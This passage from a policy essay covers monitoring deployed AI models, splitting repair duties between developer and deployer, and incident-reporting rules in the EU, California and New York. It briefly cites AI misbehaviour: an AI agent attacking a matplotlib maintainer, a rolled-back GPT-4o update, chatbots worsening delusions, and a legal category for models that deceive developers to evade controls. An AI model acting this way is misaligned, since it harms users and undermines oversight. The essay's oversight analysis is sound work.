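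A model can appear to improve when users leave, because their conversations no longer appear in the logs. Suppose 900 conversations a month come from established users, with a 1% rate of misbehavior, and 100 come from new users, with a 20% rate. The overall rate is 2.9%. If the new users stop using the product, the overall rate falls to 1% even though the model has not changed.

There may be no central log for models with public weights, because anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer won't see the conversations. A developer also sees only part of an agent's activity when the agent's operator switches between companies' models, as the operator in the matplotlib case did.

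Most logs don't record a user's race, education or income, so a monitor can't compare groups directly. Guessing these traits from people's writing would be unreliable and intrusive. A developer can instead run controlled tests in which only the apparent user changes. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a photo said to show the user, along with an unrelated request. Every model's answers varied with the person in the photo. For example, stories featured more mechanics when written for men and more nurses when written for women. The researchers recommend repeating such tests throughout deployment.

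This would catch a model that treats two people differently when they ask the same question. It wouldn't catch the kind of unfairness in the Arizona case, where everyone gets the same wrong deadline but some groups are more likely to need the right one.

### Asking people and checking what happened

User reports can show what a conversation was for and whether it succeeded. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which 26 college students used a browser extension to submit conversations with ChatGPT, along with what they had wanted, how it went and a rating. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations hadn't achieved the student's goal, and a thumbs-up button would have missed these failures. Conversations with several turns failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, so a company that counts long conversations as a sign of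 engagement may partly be counting people who are stuck. However, the students chose what to submit, and users won't report errors they don't notice.

Surveys can reach people who have stopped using a product, as well as people who run open-weight models at home. Researchers can also use them to ask about age, language or income with the person's consent, which makes surveys the simplest way to compare groups. But surveys rely on memory, and users can't report mistakes they never noticed.

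In field studies, researchers follow people as they use a model in ordinary life, and can observe such mistakes and their consequences. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. These studies are slow and expensive, though, and one that follows a few hundred people will usually miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

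Outcome data come from sources outside the product, such as hospital records, court files or election results. They include people who stopped using the product, whichever model they used, and they measure the harm itself. Galdin and Silbert's study of freelance jobs, for example, used the platform's records of whether a worker had finished the job. The main difficulty is establishing the cause. If more Arizona voters miss the deadline to confirm a signature, outdated chatbot answers may be responsible, but the new law gave everyone less time, so some increase was likely anyway. To separate the two causes, someone would have to ask those voters where they had looked up the date.

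## Who must watch, report and repair

No one is responsible for asking those voters. Election officials know who missed the deadline but not who relied on a chatbot. The chatbot's developer may have a log of the wrong answer but doesn't learn whose ballot wasn't counted. The voter may never find out that the answer was wrong.

In most products built on general-purpose models, the developer sees the model and can change it, while the deployer sees how it is used, including who the customers are and sometimes what happened to them. The person harmed may see neither. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know that a model screened the application.

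This can hide a harm that would be obvious if someone combined the records. Suppose 50 clinics run a health line on the same model, and each handles 200 Swahili conversations a month. The model gives dangerous advice in 0.5% of English conversations and 1% of Swahili ones. Each clinic would average two Swahili conversations with dangerous advice a month, compared with one at the English rate. But even at the English rate, a clinic would get two or more in about a quarter of months, so no single clinic has much reason for suspicion. Together, the clinics would have about 100 cases a month instead of the 50 expected at the English rate, and chance almost never causes a gap that large.

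### What practitioners say is missing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looked into why this kind of monitoring is so difficult. For its report NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the results into six categories of monitoring:

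- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: does it provide consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- Security: is it safe from attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow laws and other rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

A harm caused by context change can easily fall between these categories. An outdated voting deadline is a failure of functionality, but how voters rely on it is a human factors issue, and different teams may handle the two. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, where security was more prominent.

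Participants said that monitoring lacks trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. A developer doesn't know how a deployer's customers use its model unless the deployer monitors them and shares the results, which privacy commitments to those customers may forbid. Companies also have little incentive to monitor or report, since monitoring costs money and reporting an incident may expose them to legal trouble.

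Participants in the workshops still had to ask who is responsible for fixing an incident and who can act on a finding. If people who work on monitoring don't know, a deployer that discovers a problem may not know whom to call. The workshops were not a representative survey, so they don't measure how common each problem is.

### Five ways to repair a product

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, based partly on what OpenAI did about GPT-4o and Microsoft about Bing chat.

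| Repair | Who can do it | Speed | Main side effect | When it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Developer or deployer | Hours | Other answers change too | The model doesn't reliably follow them |
| Roll back the model | Mainly the developer | About a day | Users lose other improvements | The model never changed |
| Restrict a use or user group | Developer or deployer | Days | Some people lose a useful service | Nobody can reliably identify the use or group |
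| Retrain the model | Mainly the developer | Weeks or months | New faults may appear | Nobody knows what to correct |
| Withdraw the product | Developer or deployer | Hours | Everyone loses the service | People have their own copies |

New instructions are usually the quickest repair, and they work well for a single fact. A line stating Arizona's current deadline could have corrected most of the wrong answers about it the same day. Instructions are less dependable for changing how a model behaves. In Gupta and colleagues' tool-use experiments, a safety reminder nearly eliminated unsafe actions by one model, but they remained common in another.

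An instruction that helps one segment can make the model worse elsewhere. Suppose 5% of a million conversations are requests for personal advice, and a new instruction cuts harmful replies there from 2% to 1%. That prevents 500 harmful replies. If the instruction also makes the model needlessly refuse 0.5% of the other requests, it causes 4,750 refusals. The change may still be worthwhile if the harm is serious, but the deployer has to measure both effects to judge that.

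Rolling back the GPT-4o update worked because the update had caused the problem. Rollback can't fix misbehavior caused only by a change in context, because the model is the same one that was released. A company can sometimes reverse the context change instead, for instance by switching off a memory feature or removing an agent's permission to publish.

Restricting how people use a model can cause little disruption, as when Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats, but cutting off a group of users is harder to justify. Blocking Swahili on the health line would stop the dangerous advice, but it would also deny Swahili speakers the good advice that everyone else gets. Some would presumably turn to another chatbot that nobody monitors for this problem.

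Retraining can correct the model itself, but it is slow and, as the GPT-4o episode shows, can also create faults. Withdrawal is the surest way to stop harm from a product that runs on a company's servers, but it comes too late for models with public weights, which one workshop participant called "impossible to retract".

Any of these repairs can destroy evidence of the cause, so a company should save a copy of the original system first. EU law has a related rule for high-risk systems. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

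### What has to be reported

Four sets of incident-reporting rules are especially relevant. The last column deals with a harm that builds up slowly in one group of users, without any dramatic event.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Must a company report a slow harm to one group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Core rules delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 | 2 to 15 days | Sometimes |
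| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Sometimes |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Probably almost never |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly based on their use. The category includes many systems for hiring, education and access to essential services, along with safety components of some regulated products. In the Act's terms, a startup that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the tool's "provider", and the employer using it is the "deployer".

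The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

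This definition can include a slow harm. If a hiring tool gradually comes to discriminate unlawfully against an ethnic group, that could breach fundamental rights even though no single rejection stands out. But a provider could argue that a tool working as it did at release hasn't malfunctioned, and that a small difference in outcomes across thousands of applicants isn't an incident. The reporting deadline also depends on when someone becomes aware of the problem, and a provider that never compares outcomes between groups may stay unaware for years.

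Official guidance could settle some of this. The European Commission published a draft in September 2025 but still had not published the final version in summer 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Most of the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for safety components of products. It didn't explicitly postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in an online policy tracker, lists both duties as applying to some product-related systems since August 2, 2026. However, the rules that define which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so a provider might argue that it has no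 duty to report yet.

The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the main rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption is poorly suited to context change. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could remain exempt for as long as its design stayed the same, even if its applicants or their writing habits changed greatly.

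### The most advanced models in the EU

The AI Act sets separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, for example by demanding information, access to a model or a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

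Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the code must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give deployers and users a clear way to report them. After an initial report, they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

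Because the code requires companies to look at outside sources, it is better suited to slow harms than a rule that applies only after a company notices something. A study showing that a model gives one group dangerous medical advice could prompt an investigation. But companies only have to report harm that is serious and linked to the model. If a chatbot made thousands of people slightly worse at recognizing an illness, as in the British medical trial, the company probably wouldn't have to report it unless someone could connect it to serious injuries.

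The evidence may be gone by the time anyone makes that connection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's view that early warning signs are often scattered and easily overwritten, so providers should record them continuously. The Commission also says reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

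The 2026 regulation removed one obstacle to finding unfair harms by letting developers and deployers of any AI system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct serious bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data won't work, and they must delete the data afterward. However, the new provision doesn't oblige a general-purpose model's developer to check for bias.

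### California and New York

California's law is mainly about catastrophes. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an archive of AI laws, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
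- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that worsened a thousand people's delusions, one at a time over a year, would almost certainly not qualify. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with fewer is exempt even if hundreds of millions of people use it.

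This was a deliberate choice, and other laws cover discrimination and defective products. But those laws mostly depend on someone discovering the harm and complaining, which is hardest when the harm is slow and spread over many people.

New York's law will probably have the same gap, because the legislature amended it to resemble California's more closely. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it will give developers less time to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment limited the definition of a large developer to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

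### Can a company disclaim a use it profits from?

California also requires developers to publish a new frontier model's intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and the languages it supports. This is close to Friedman and Nissenbaum's advice to state a system's limits. The information can help deployers. For example, a clinic that needs Swahili but doesn't see it listed knows to test the model in Swahili or choose another.

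Usage policies serve a similar purpose for the public, but less well. The notice for the nationality program could have said "for lawyers". If a company advertises help with almost anything and then lists the exceptions in a long legal document, it can't expect most users to know them.

In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI argues that he broke its terms of use. There is a reasonable case for such a defense. No company can prevent every misuse, and clear limits give users fair warning and the company grounds to suspend an account. If these limits never counted in a company's defense, developers might remove features that help most people.

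The defense is much weaker when a company can see the use in its own traffic, earns money from it and has added features that encourage it. The company can still restrict the use, but can't plausibly call it unforeseen. Enforcement is a good test of whether a restriction is real. Participants told Rao and colleagues that many organizations don't monitor for violations of their terms. Earlier research found little public information on how developers respond to violations or whether users can appeal.

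The EU has adopted a stricter approach to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned systems that generate them. The ban covers even systems that the provider never intended for this purpose, if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule could apply to emotional dependence on chatbots, although adequate safeguards would be much harder to define for conversations than for images.

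Elsewhere the AI Act gives more weight to disclaimers. A company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally give the new one information and technical access, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This exception protects a developer from a use it doesn't want, but it could leave the new provider without the information needed to make the product safe.

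### Developer or deployer?

The argument for holding developers responsible is that they have the most expertise and, unlike a small clinic, can retrain the model and compare problems across many deployers. The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the context. A clinic that runs a health line knows who calls and can have a nurse check the advice, while the developer may not know that the line exists.

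The deployer and the developer should divide the work. The deployer should test the product with its own users, watch what happens to them and stop the service if necessary. The developer should warn deployers about known weaknesses, collect their reports and correct faults that recur. Neither can do its part if the other withholds information, so their contract should say what each will share and how quickly.

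The EU also divides supervision. The Commission's AI Office handles most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and national authorities handle most systems that other companies build. A problem with the health line could therefore involve a national authority for the product and the AI Office for the model. In summer 2026, only a few countries had given the Commission a single point of contact.

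### Privacy and visibility

More sharing makes harms that develop slowly easier to find, but it also gives more people access to private conversations. Removing names may not protect privacy, because the times and details of an agent's actions can sometimes identify its user. The trade-off matters most for people in distress, because their conversations are the most intimate and a model's mistakes can hurt them the most.

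The clinics could avoid much of the problem by sharing only counts. If each reports 200 Swahili conversations and two confirmed cases of dangerous advice, the developer can detect the pattern without reading any of the conversations. The developer will probably need a few transcripts to find the cause, and the clinics could ask patients for permission to share them. Even counts can reveal private information when a group is very small, so the clinics should combine small groups before sharing their counts.

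### Outside researchers and incident databases

Companies have good reasons to do most of the monitoring themselves. They already hold the data, can act on it quickly, and would risk users' privacy by sharing it. But they also decide what to look for and what to publish. Outsiders ran the medical trial and the large tests of voting information, while staff at OpenAI and Anthropic produced the estimates of crises and disempowerment among users, and neither group could easily have done the other's work.

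The EU code requires companies to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. One workshop participant complained that outside evaluations are often one-off, which makes them poor at detecting gradual change. A company could let approved researchers submit a question every month, then run it on its own logs and return only the totals. The researchers would have to trust the company to run it honestly, unless an auditor could check.

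Public incident databases mostly record memorable events. Rao and colleagues list three, run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and MIT, and note that such databases use different criteria. Participants said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer became an entry after he wrote about it, but a job applicant whose chance of a place fell from 20% to 15% has no incident to describe. Earlier researchers had asked how any reporting system could capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

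Government reporting systems may not fill this gap. Members of the public can report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has to review only developers' reports. Those reports are exempt from public records requests. The office will publish annual summaries starting in 2027, but they will contain only anonymized and combined information.

Databases could also accept entries that describe patterns. Each would name the model, the group and the period, and give the rate of harm alongside a comparison rate. The 50 clinics could file one without naming a patient, and any company that had signed the EU code would be expected to look for it.
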